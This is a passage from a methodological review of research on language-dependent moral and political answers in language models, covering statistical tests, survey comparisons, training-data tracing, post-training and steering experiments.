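Researchers can still test the foreign-language explanation in models. If models become more lenient when they reason in a less familiar language, those trained mostly on English should be more lenient in Chinese, and those trained mostly on Chinese should be more lenient in English. This pattern would resemble the crossover between native English and native Spanish speakers.

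The published rates from Li and colleagues show no such crossover. On the Chinese dilemmas, eight of the nine models blamed fewer narrators when told to reason in Chinese, whichever language the story was in. These included all four models from Chinese companies (Ernie, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM). Only Nemotron, from the American company Nvidia, became harsher. The leniency of the Chinese companies' models counts against unfamiliarity as the explanation, unless those companies also trained their models mainly on English. The results fit better with something the models have learned about judging in Chinese, or with an effect of the instruction itself. Running the same four cells in several more languages would show whether the leniency is specific to Chinese.

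## Checking whether the gap follows the values of the speakers

If cultural conditioning causes a language gap, the model's answer on each item should move towards the values of the people who speak the prompt language. The answers should move furthest on the items where speakers of the two languages disagree most. A researcher can test this by comparing the model's answers with surveys of both groups.

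### The direction test

For item *i*, let *s_i* be the model's answer in the other language minus its answer in English. Let *h_i* be the average answer of the other language's speakers minus that of English speakers. The researcher then fits the line

*s_i = a + b h_i + e_i*.

Here *a* is a level shift, *e_i* is the unexplained remainder, and *b* is the share of the difference between the two populations that the model reproduces. If *b* is 1, the model's answers change as much as people's do. If *b* is 0, the language may still change the answers, but in ways unrelated to how the two populations differ.

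If *h_i* were instead the distance between the speakers' answer and the model's English answer, the English answer would appear on both sides of the equation, and chance errors in it would make *b* look positive.

In an invented example, a model rates how justifiable three actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

| | Divorce | Euthanasia | Cheating on taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 7 | 6 | 2 |
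| Speakers of language X | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Model in English | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Model in X | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Difference between speakers (*h*) | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference between the model's answers (*s*) | +1 | −2 | +1 |

The model's answers clearly vary with the language, but both *a* and *b* are 0 in this example, and the model's answers in X are further from those of X's speakers than its English answers were. Two of the three answers move in the expected direction, and the one on taxes matches the speakers' average exactly, but random movement would get at least two of three directions right half the time. If the model had reproduced half of each difference, it would have answered 5.5, 5.5 and 2.5.

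Poor comprehension can also make *b* positive. If speakers of X hold more moderate views than English speakers on most items, a model that chooses the middle of the scale because it understands X poorly will seem to follow their values. The researcher should also calculate *b* for other populations. If the model's answers in Hindi match the views of Russian speakers as well as those of Hindi speakers, the match is not specific to Hindi speakers.

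### Distance, correlation and the Mantel test

Most studies use other measures. One is the distance between the model's answers *m_i* and the survey averages *H_i*, for example

*d = √( Σ(m_i − H_i)² / n )*.

In the example, the distance to the values of X's speakers is 1.9 for the English answers and 2.4 for the answers in X, so the answers in X are farther from those values. The 2.4 alone would not show this. Answers can also move toward the speakers' values and still be far from them, as Haslett and colleagues found with Chinese prompts.

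Another measure is the correlation between the model's ratings and the speakers' ratings across items. It ignores uniform shifts in the ratings, which is useful if the model uses the scale differently in each language. However, people in most countries judge taking a bribe more harshly than divorce, so a model that does the same will correlate with all of them. In the example, the model's English answers have a correlation of 0.76 with the answers of X speakers, even though they match English speakers perfectly, while its answers in X have a correlation of only 0.19.

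With many languages, a researcher can also test whether the model's answers differ most between languages whose speakers' values differ most. For each pair of languages, the researcher calculates the distance between the model's two sets of answers and the distance between the two populations' values, then correlates these distances across all pairs. Nine languages give 36 pairs, but each language appears in eight of them, so one odd set of Danish answers would affect eight pairs. An ordinary significance test would be misleading because the pairs are not independent.

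The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling the language names in one of the two sets of distances and recalculating the correlation thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real one. With three languages there are only six possible orders, so p can't fall below 1/6. With four languages the minimum is 1/24, or about .04.

The test is popular in ecology, but *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) notes that it can miss real associations and produce too many false positives. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes a problem that a variant of the test has when measurements from neighboring places resemble each other. Languages may pose a similar problem. Hindi and Bengali, for example, are related, and their speakers live in neighboring regions, so the model's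 answers in the two languages may be similar, and so may the speakers' values, for reasons unrelated to conditioning.

Distances also have no sign, so the Mantel test can't replace the direction test. If Danish speakers condemn bribery much more than Bengali speakers do, but a model condemns it much more in Bengali, the Mantel test will still count the large difference as a match.

### Moral questionnaires

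An early comparison, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2023), tested models that turn sentences into embeddings but don't write answers. It used these embeddings to score how good or bad sentences were in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. For simple actions, the scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.74 to 0.86. But on the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, none of the models matched the average answers from the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic or China. Even the relative importance of the foundations differed.

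These models often reacted to single words, so the mismatch may not reflect values. One model scored the German for "pure poison" as good, probably because the German word for poison, *Gift*, looks like the English word "gift". The researchers also had to rephrase several statements that the models had scored the wrong way round.

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four chat models in eight languages, using the official translations and 100 runs per language. Language had a significant effect on the scores for all six foundations. Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to each language instead of imposing English norms, but a significant effect shows only that the answers vary by language, not that they follow the speakers' values.

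The direction of the variation mostly counts against cultural conditioning. Aksoy grouped English, French, Spanish and Russian as the languages of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations, and compared them with Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. Placing Russian in the first group is debatable. The table lists the average for the WEIRD languages first.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mistral NeMo | Llama 3.1 8B |
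|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.64 / 4.27 | 4.70 / 4.07 | 3.97 / 3.13 | 4.04 / 3.59 |
| Authority | 3.59 / 3.81 | 3.58 / 3.24 | 3.26 / 2.99 | 3.43 / 2.75 |
| Purity | 3.47 / 3.21 | 3.37 / 3.06 | 2.84 / 2.60 | 2.79 / 2.60 |

Earlier research has stressed the importance of loyalty, authority and purity in several non-Western cultures. Yet all four models scored loyalty and purity lower in the non-WEIRD languages, and only GPT-4o-mini scored authority higher. Mistral NeMo and Llama scored all six foundations lower in those languages, which looks like a shift in the overall level of their scores.

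Aksoy also compared the models with 100 human respondents in each of six languages. GPT-4o-mini's scores for loyalty and authority did not differ significantly from the human scores. But this comparison appears to pool the languages, so a model that scored too high in Arabic and too low in French could still match the human scores overall. When the languages were compared separately, the models' scores were closest to the human scores in English and further away in Arabic and Japanese. Aksoy did not test whether the models' answers in Arabic were closer to Arabic speakers' answers than their answers in English were.

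### Survey questions in dozens of languages

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study about which actions can be justified. They used the official questionnaires, so the model received almost the same wording as the human respondents. They averaged ten answers for each question in each language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews conducted in each language.

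The model's pattern of answers across the survey questions matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Its answers differed less between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries and other countries than people's answers did. Within each group, its answers differed slightly more between countries than people's did, except between countries that share a language.

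The pattern depended on the topic. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. Its answers on bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims hardly varied, because they were disapproving almost everywhere. On political violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's answers did.

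Some of the compression comes from the method. Twelve Spanish-speaking countries and territories get identical model scores, as do seven Arabic-speaking ones. Most Kenyan respondents answered in English, so Kenya's score is 86% English and can't differ much from Britain's. The method shrinks differences between WEIRD countries and others whatever the model has learned.

Weak cultural conditioning could also produce compression. If a model reproduced half of every difference between populations, all the distances would halve, even though every answer moved in the right direction. The slightly larger distances within each group don't fit such a uniform effect. But Vicario and colleagues would have had to compare the model's Thai answers with its English ones to find out whether the Thai answers moved towards those of Thai people.

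*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tests more directly whether changing the language moves answers toward the views of its speakers. Four models predicted how people in various societies would rate the appropriateness of everyday behavior. Prompting in the local language instead of English raised the average correlation between predicted and actual differences between societies by .04 to .12. The models predicted too little variation between societies, and prompting in the local language removed 22 to 69% of that shortfall.

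To check whether the added variation was accurate, the researchers tested every combination of four societies and four languages. The variation matched the surveyed differences better than English prompts did in two of the models, but not in the other two. A model's answers can therefore become more varied without becoming much more accurate. This task measures what models know about other people more than how they judge for themselves.

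Two studies that tested GPT-4o-mini seem to disagree about it. Aksoy considers it relatively well aligned with people across languages, while Vicario and colleagues find that it blurs the differences between countries. The studies' measures can explain much of this disagreement. A model that gives similar, moderate answers in every language can come close to the human average on several scales while reproducing few of the differences between populations. The questions also differ, since agreeing that loyalty matters is a different judgment from deciding whether divorce can be justified.

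### Native speakers' values and the training text

Farid and colleagues tested whether speakers' values predicted models' choices in moral dilemmas. Native speakers had judged the dilemmas in six languages, and the test used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) scores of the people who judged each one. Care scores did not predict the models' choices in any language, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, no foundation's scores did. Fairness scores were negatively associated with the models' choices in English and positively associated with them in Spanish.

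This may be weaker evidence against cultural conditioning than it seems, because the models read only the dilemmas, not the MFQ-2 scores of the people who judged them. If the dilemmas were assigned at random, people's scores would be unrelated to the dilemmas they judged, and even a model that perfectly copied the average Hindi speaker would show no association with the scores. A better test would compare the models' choices with how speakers of each language judged the same dilemmas.

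Farid and colleagues also examined the ethical theories that Qwen3.5-27B used in its explanations. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was more common. The researchers consider the Hindi result broadly consistent with an emphasis on duty in South Asia. But the Arabic, Chinese and Russian explanations were mostly utilitarian, like the English ones, and one match among six languages could easily be luck.

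They then traced answers by another model, OLMo-2-32B, to its public training text, using a search tool that found exact phrases from the answers in training documents. Only about 3% of the words and word parts in the English answers overlapped with the retrieved passages, so the model was not simply copying moral verdicts. Among documents with a web address, 97% of those matching English answers were in English, 89% of those matching Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85% of those matching Spanish answers were in Spanish. The proportions were even higher for Arabic, Hindi and Russian.

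The cultural origin of the matching documents is more informative than their language, since a Hindi phrase would be expected to appear mostly in Hindi documents. The documents for Chinese, Hindi and Russian came mainly from the corresponding regions, but the researchers could not confidently identify the origin of many Arabic and Spanish ones. Cultural conditioning requires local text, so these results leave it possible. Farid and colleagues caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the judgment.

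### Do answers follow institutions?

Powdthavee compared languages by the institutions their speakers live under instead of by the values those speakers report in surveys. He combined indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom into a measure of the institutional distance between each pair of languages. Six models rated scenarios in Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. He preregistered both studies, recording his predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

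Study 1, with 48,128 ratings, did not support the predictions. Its scenarios stated outright that institutions were failing. The average standard deviation between languages was 0.188 for these scenarios and 0.200 for the control dilemmas about private life (p = .594). The Mantel correlation with institutional distance was .376 but not significant (p = .101).

Study 2 added versions that left open how well the institutions work. In one scenario, a driver who has done nothing wrong pays a police officer to avoid a charge. In the explicit version, contesting such charges rarely succeeds, while in the implicit version, outcomes vary. If explicit wording triggers a uniform trained answer, as Powdthavee suspects, the implicit version may trigger it too, because both versions mention the officer's offer to settle the matter for a payment, which a model could recognize as a bribe.

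| Test in Study 2 | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Languages differ more with implicit than explicit wording (primary) | *d* = 0.37 | .086 |
| Languages differ more with implicit wording than on control dilemmas (secondary) | *d* = 1.11 | .007 |
| Languages differ more with explicit wording than on control dilemmas (secondary) | *d* = 0.60 | .142 |
| Mantel correlation, implicit wording | *r* = .158 | .206 |
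| Mantel correlation, explicit wording | *r* = −.277 | .959 |
| Mantel correlation, control dilemmas | *r* = −.050 | .513 |
| Mantel correlation, implicit wording, without Chinese (exploratory) | *r* = .517 | .033 |

The *d* values give each difference in standard deviations. The significant secondary result depends on the control dilemmas as much as on the implicit scenarios. The published standard deviations average 0.180 for the implicit scenarios, below the 0.200 for the control dilemmas in Study 1. The contrast in Study 2 therefore arose because its control dilemmas varied less between languages. Powdthavee notes elsewhere that the two studies probably differed in their scenarios and model versions.

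The number of translations may also have contributed. The control and explicit scenarios had two translations per language, one literal and one more natural, while the implicit scenarios had only a literal one. Averaging over two translations reduces accidental effects of wording, so the implicit scenarios could vary more between languages for that reason alone.

Powdthavee also found that the correlation with institutional distance was higher for implicit than for explicit wording (p = .036). This result is doubtful, because the published test statistic can be reproduced only by treating all 36 language pairs as independent. He had planned to correct for multiple tests but didn't, and the result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests.

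Powdthavee writes in the abstract that differences under implicit wording were associated with institutional differences, "with one theoretically informative exception", which is Chinese. He removed Chinese after seeing that the models answered almost alike in Chinese and Danish, which are furthest apart on the indices, and very differently in Chinese and Hindi, which are close. He argues that training pulls Chinese answers towards Western values and that political moderation distorts some of them further. But if Chinese answers resemble Danish ones, and Danish answers are far from Hindi ones, the gap between Chinese and Hindi answers needs no separate explanation.

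Any one of the nine languages could have been left out. Multiplying the p-value of .033 by nine, a deliberately strict correction for choosing the best of the nine results, gives about .30. It would be fairer to leave out each language in turn and report all nine correlations. Powdthavee is more careful in the discussion than in the abstract, calling the result without Chinese "hypothesis-generating" until a new preregistered study repeats it.

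Chinese is also especially useful to keep because it has low scores on the indices but plenty of training text. Many other languages whose speakers live under weaker institutions, such as Swahili and Bengali, have less text, so without Chinese it is harder to distinguish a correlation with institutions from one with the amount of training text. Poor comprehension is still unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation for the control dilemmas was slightly negative even without Chinese.

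The individual ratings give some support to the institutional account. Paying a bribe was rated markedly less acceptable in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali, as Powdthavee predicted. But the ratings were consistently most permissive in Hindi, although India does not have the worst corruption score.

### Whose values should the answers match?

National surveys try to represent all adults, not just those who write online, so a model that accurately absorbed the values in Hindi text could still miss the Indian average and fail even a well-run direction test. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence against cultural conditioning than a successful test is for it.

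Questionnaire studies often use unrepresentative samples. The human data that Hämmerl and colleagues used came mostly from universities, and the respondents were highly educated and leaned left. In the German, American and Czech data, people within a country seemed to differ more than the countries did. A researcher can check how much the sample matters by repeating the comparison with only the younger or better-educated respondents, who may be more like the people who write online text.

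Researchers also have to decide which country's values to compare with the answers in each language. Wedgwood and colleagues used survey data from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic, from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico for Spanish, and from Great Britain, Kenya and the United States for English. A researcher who chooses among three countries after seeing the answers has three chances to find a match, so researchers should choose the country beforehand. Reporting the result for every country where the language is spoken also helps.

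Some surveys allow a closer match between language and speakers. In the data that Vicario and colleagues used, 53% of respondents in Kazakhstan answered in Kazakh and 47% in Russian, and Switzerland has interviews in German, French and Italian. Comparing language groups within one country would hold national institutions constant. If the model's answers in Kazakh and Russian differed in the same way as the two groups' answers, it would be hard to attribute the match to institutions.

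Studies that compare only two languages are the most likely to find a match with speakers' values by chance. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which models gave more relationship-focused answers in Chinese and more individualistic ones in English. This fits common expectations about the two cultures, but a difference on a single trait can point in only two directions, so it would point in the expected one half the time by chance.

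Adding items to the test adds less evidence when views on them tend to go together, as they do for homosexuality, abortion, divorce and casual sex. One slanted translation of the response scale, or one trained habit, could move the model's answers on all four in the expected direction. A stricter test includes some items that one population judges more harshly than the other and some that it judges more mildly, because a general shift towards harsher or milder answers could not match both kinds.

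## Tracing the gap to training data and to the model's internals

Even if a model's answers in Hindi move towards the views of Hindi speakers, prompts alone can't show that Hindi training text is the reason. The model may have learned about India from English text, with the Hindi prompt acting as a cue to use it, or its developer may have trained it differently in Hindi. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes a similar problem in comparing models from different regions. The region affects a model's training text, the languages it supports and the rules for moderating its answers, and outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

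To get better evidence, a researcher needs to search the training data for text that expresses the values in question, train copies of a model with and without that text, and ask every copy the same questions in several languages. If the text caused a language gap, it should change the answers most in the language it was written in. The search alone isn't enough because, as Farid and colleagues caution, a document can match an answer without having caused it.

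### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to trace models' answers to their training data. The study examined how favorably models describe governments and leaders, but it didn't test moral judgments. The researchers argue that governments influence models indirectly, by filling the web with text that developers later use for training.

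Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million of the nearly 190 million pages matched, or 1.64%. There were about 41 times as many matching pages as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

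The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether GPT and Claude models had memorized phrases typical of the state articles. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models' training data therefore probably included such text, but the test can't show whether it affected their answers.

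To test for an effect, the researchers trained copies of Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 more documents. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted but state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on general Chinese web text. The researchers then gave every copy the same English training in following instructions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had not been trained on the extra documents.

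After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but less so, which means that a better command of Chinese or exposure to Chinese news in general cannot fully explain the change. The scripted news affected answers in English too, but its effect was strongest in Chinese, so text in one language can produce a gap between languages.

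The experiment can't show how large the effect is in commercial models. The copies were trained on the news after all their other text, and models tend to be influenced more by the text they are trained on last. The 80% figure also measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much.

### Auditing commercial models

If commercial models learned from such text, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from which prompt. On 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance, so a general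 tendency to sound more positive in Chinese can't explain the result.

With language models as judges and a larger set of questions, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favorable in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results. These models are now old, but the researchers report replicating the main audit with the newest models available at publication.

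The researchers also tested models on 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more likely models were to favor its government more in the national language than in English. Many of these languages have little training text, but poor competence probably doesn't explain the pattern, because it didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages.

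Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own. The audit results are compatible with several causes, and the training experiment used a small model. Together, the studies provide strong evidence that state media contribute to the political gap.

### What the political evidence implies for moral judgments

The study makes cultural conditioning of moral judgments more plausible, because it shows that a model can learn a slant from text in one language and express it most strongly in that language. It doesn't show that Arabic training text is why a model judges abortion more harshly in Arabic, or that Chinese training text makes a model more lenient when it reasons in Chinese.

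Moral views may also be harder to pass on in this way. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and uses a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. No central institution sets the wording of ordinary writing about divorce or family duty, and people in the same country contradict each other. Religious teaching comes closer to meeting these conditions, since many websites repeat the same passages. The topics of bribery and the police, which Powdthavee studied, may come closer still, because state media also write about how well institutions work.

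A similar experiment on moral values would be feasible with an open model. For example, a researcher could train one copy of the model on Hindi articles that urge young people to accept their parents' choice of spouse, and another copy on Hindi articles about marriage that take no side and have the same average length. Both copies would then rate how acceptable it is to refuse an arranged marriage, from 0 to 100.

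| | Asked in English | Asked in Hindi | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that take no side | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| Articles that urge acceptance | 66 | 52 | 14 |
| Effect of the articles' message | −4 | −12 | +8 |

The message lowered the Hindi rating by 12 points and the English rating by 4, so it added 8 points to the gap. The researcher should repeat the training with different random seeds, because two copies can differ by chance even when trained on the same text.

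This would show that such text can widen a gap, but not that it caused the gap in a model people already use. To show that, the researcher would have to remove the text from the model's original training data and train it again, which is extremely expensive for a large model. The researcher would also need to replace the removed text with other Hindi text of similar length and quality. Otherwise the model would have less Hindi to learn from, and any change might come from poorer comprehension.

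### Training small models on two languages

Small models are practical to train from scratch. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each to find out whether adding a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They trained some on English alone and the others on English plus one of eight languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German.

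Separately trained models store words as numbers in different coordinate systems, so the researchers rotated one model's numbers to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They checked where 1,000 other concepts fell on 50 contrasts, such as individual versus collective. As a baseline, they compared English-only models that differed only in their random seeds.

For all eight languages, the bilingual models differed from the English-only models by more than the average difference between English-only models. This held when the models trained on the same amount of English, when they trained for the same number of steps, and when they trained on different English documents. But the margin of error was wide for some languages, and the researchers trained each bilingual combination with only one seed.

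If the same happens in large models, English isn't a neutral baseline. In the invented marriage experiment, comparing only the final English and Hindi answers wouldn't show that the Hindi articles lowered the English rating by 4 points.

Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test whether these differences change what a model writes, and they don't know what causes the differences. The added text might carry different associations, or a small model might have too little capacity for both languages. Training other models on English and computer code would show how much adding any second kind of text moves the concepts.

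### When script and grammar carry the effect

A model can also transfer what it learns between similar languages, even if their speakers have little in common culturally. In the training experiment by Waight and colleagues, news in simplified Chinese also influenced answers in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. That order matches how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each shares with simplified Chinese.

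A Japanese prompt could therefore bring out a slant from Chinese state news. A researcher who compared only Japanese and English might mistake this slant for a Japanese view, although it would be a non-cultural language effect caused by the characters Japanese shares with Chinese.

Lee and colleagues trained models on moral reasoning in one language and tested them in another. Korean and Hindi both put the verb at the end of the sentence, and training on either raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4, although China and Korea both have a Confucian tradition. Lee and colleagues conclude that linguistic similarity helps transfer and cultural similarity doesn't. The differences are small and come from few languages, so the evidence is only suggestive. The benchmark also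 doesn't measure a model's own values.

### How post-training creates or hides a gap

*Post-training* is the training a model receives after learning from large amounts of text, and it includes safety training. It can create a gap between languages, as Anthropic suggests it may have done in Claude, or hide a gap that came from the text.

Suppose a developer trains a model towards a rating of 80 for a contested act. If the training closes a share *s* of the distance, a rating *x* becomes

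*x + s(80 − x)*.

In the table, *s* is 0.9 where the training works well and 0.3 where it works poorly.

| How well post-training works | English before → after | Arabic before → after | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well in English, poorly in Arabic | 60 → 78 | 60 → 66 | 0 → 12 |
| Well in both | 70 → 79 | 50 → 77 | 20 → 2 |
| Well in English, poorly in Arabic | 70 → 79 | 50 → 59 | 20 → 20 |

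In the top row, post-training creates the whole gap. In the middle row, it hides nearly all of a gap that came from the text. In the bottom row, it moves both ratings but leaves the gap the same size. A finished model with a gap of 12 might therefore have learned nothing different from Arabic text, while one with a gap of 2 might have learned a large difference.

The best check is to compare the same model's answers in both languages before and after post-training. This requires access to the base model, whose answers the researcher has to read from the probabilities it assigns to the options.

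Another option is to compare models that share their early training. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) tested two models built on Mistral Small 3.1. Sarvam-m, which an Indian company adapted for users in India, gave better advice in English and Hindi than in the other languages tested. Magistral, Mistral's own version, did better in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Because the models started from the same base, later training probably caused the difference. But the study measured the quality of advice, and the values in it might not follow the same pattern.

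Even post-training in one language may affect a model's answers in others. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) further trained a model that had been trained to express compassion, using only English data on either general helpfulness or programming. The paper reports that helpfulness training weakened compassion more than programming training did, in Hindi and Malay as well as English. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference wasn't significant in any of the three languages (p = .23 in English, .11 in Hindi and .83 in Malay). If the effect is real, a developer could change a model's moral answers in Hindi by post-training it only in English.

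Some restrictions on a model's answers are deliberate. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to limit politically sensitive content. Waight and colleagues found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions. The difference may reflect regulation, training text or both. If a developer applies the same restrictions in every language, the gap between languages may be small even though every answer is slanted.

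### Probing and steering

Some researchers look for moral values inside the model. Each layer of the model represents the prompt as lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers use *probing* to look for information in these numbers, and *steering* to change them and see whether the answers change.

A common method begins with pairs of texts that describe the same dilemma but end in opposite choices, such as returning a lost wallet or keeping it. The researcher records the hidden states at one layer and averages them separately for the two choices. If the averages are *μ₁* for returning the wallet and *μ₂* for keeping it, the direction from one to the other is

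*v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / |μ₁ − μ₂|*.

Dividing by the length of the difference gives *v* a length of 1. To probe a new text, the researcher measures how far its hidden state *h* lies along *v*. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of *v* while the model is answering:

*h′ = h + αv*.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for returning the wallet and (1, 1) for keeping it. The direction would be (1, 0). A new state of (0.5, 2) lies 0.5 along it, and steering with *α* = 1.5 turns that state into (2, 2). If steering makes the model recommend returning the wallet more often, the direction affects its choice. A direction can separate texts well in a probe but have no effect in steering, for example if it represents the length of the options.

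### Steering models towards Chinese social values

Xu, Xu and colleagues (September 2026) used this method in *Same Values, Different Languages?* to study 12 values, including harmony, patriotism and integrity. They call these Chinese Social Values, which are identical to the "core socialist values" promoted by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote dilemmas in Chinese based on news from the party newspaper *People's Daily*. After human review, the researchers translated the remaining 14,400 dilemmas into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic.

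The researchers measured how strongly four models agreed with the choice that upheld the value, then steered the models in the layers where the two choices differed most. The table gives agreement before and after steering, apparently rescaled so that 100 is the maximum.

| | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 → 94.6 | 93.7 → 96.9 | 90.2 → 96.1 | 89.6 → 96.2 |
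| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 → 91.5 | 89.0 → 90.8 | 91.8 → 92.1 | 87.3 → 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 → 92.0 | 88.5 → 92.6 | 87.0 → 92.5 | 81.7 → 99.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 → 83.4 | 88.1 → 91.6 | 79.6 → 89.8 | 91.4 → 93.2 |

None of the models agreed most strongly in Chinese, though one might expect them to if Chinese prompts brought out these values. But the test isn't well suited to finding distinctively Chinese values, because people in many countries would reject the opposing choice, which puts personal or short-term gain first.

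Xu and colleagues also report that directions derived from Chinese text worked in the other five languages, so the models seem to represent these choices in partly the same way across languages. The shared direction might represent patriotism or integrity, or a more general contrast between selfish and considerate behavior. It could even make a model more willing to agree with any statement. Llama's near-perfect score in Russian after steering is a reason to check for this by including statements the model ought to reject.

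### Values that move together

Cultural values may also be hard to change one at a time. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) tested this with two dimensions that researchers use to summarize the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

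When Dang and colleagues asked survey questions directly, Llama refused up to 30% of them, and 40% of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate dilemmas that forced a choice, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with ones that employees choose, and selected 600. They measured each model's preference from the probabilities it gave the two options. They also call this probing, although it uses the model's output, not its hidden states. They used half of the dilemmas to find the steering directions and the other half to test them.

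In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, steering the hidden states along one dimension of values also moved answers along the other, much as the two are correlated in people. Giving the model a national persona instead had the same effect.

If language has a similar effect, text that makes a model more secular could also make it more supportive of self-expression, even if the text never mentions self-expression. A model that matches a language's speakers on both dimensions would then be weaker evidence of cultural conditioning than two independent matches. However, Dang and colleagues used English dilemmas, so their study doesn't show whether the same connections exist in other languages.

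In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra examined only the models' answers, although the title suggests similar internal evidence. They asked five models 20 questions that mentioned no culture, in six languages, and translated the answers into English. Another model then assigned each answer to one of six cultures, usually the one associated with the prompt language. There was no neutral category, and an answer could be classified as Indian because it mentioned an Indian bank, which isn't evidence of its values. Jain and Chopra suggest that the amount of training text about a culture in each language explains the link, but they didn't test this.

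### Why a shared direction doesn't locate the cause

Finding a direction that works in every language doesn't explain why the model's answers differ between languages. Suppose hidden states lie 2.0 along a direction for family duty when the prompt is in English and 3.0 when it is in Hindi. This difference could arise because Hindi training text taught the model to give duty more weight, because the translator chose a stronger word for "duty", because post-training was uneven across languages, or because the model inferred that the user was Indian.

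Steering can narrow a gap without acting on its cause. In Xu and colleagues' study, steering reduced the gap between Mistral's Chinese and English scores from 24.5 points to 8.2. If Mistral had scored low in Chinese because it misunderstood the dilemmas, pushing it towards the expected choice would still have raised its score.

A better test leaves the prompt in Hindi but changes the hidden state so that it lies 2.0 along the direction, as it does in English. If the answer then matches the English one, the difference along that direction probably causes the gap. If the answer doesn't change, the gap arises elsewhere, perhaps in a later layer. The researcher should also make equally large changes along random directions, since any disturbance might alter the answer.

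This locates the difference inside the model but doesn't explain what caused it. To find the cause, the researcher can repeat the measurement in the copies from a training experiment. If only the copy trained on the articles urging acceptance moves from 2.0 to 3.0 in Hindi, the articles caused the move. The translation can't be responsible because every copy received the same questions. The method requires access to a model's hidden states, so outside researchers can't apply it to most leading commercial models.

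## Combining the checks in one study

Most researchers can only send prompts to a finished model, but they can still narrow down the causes of a language gap by running all the checks on the same dilemmas.

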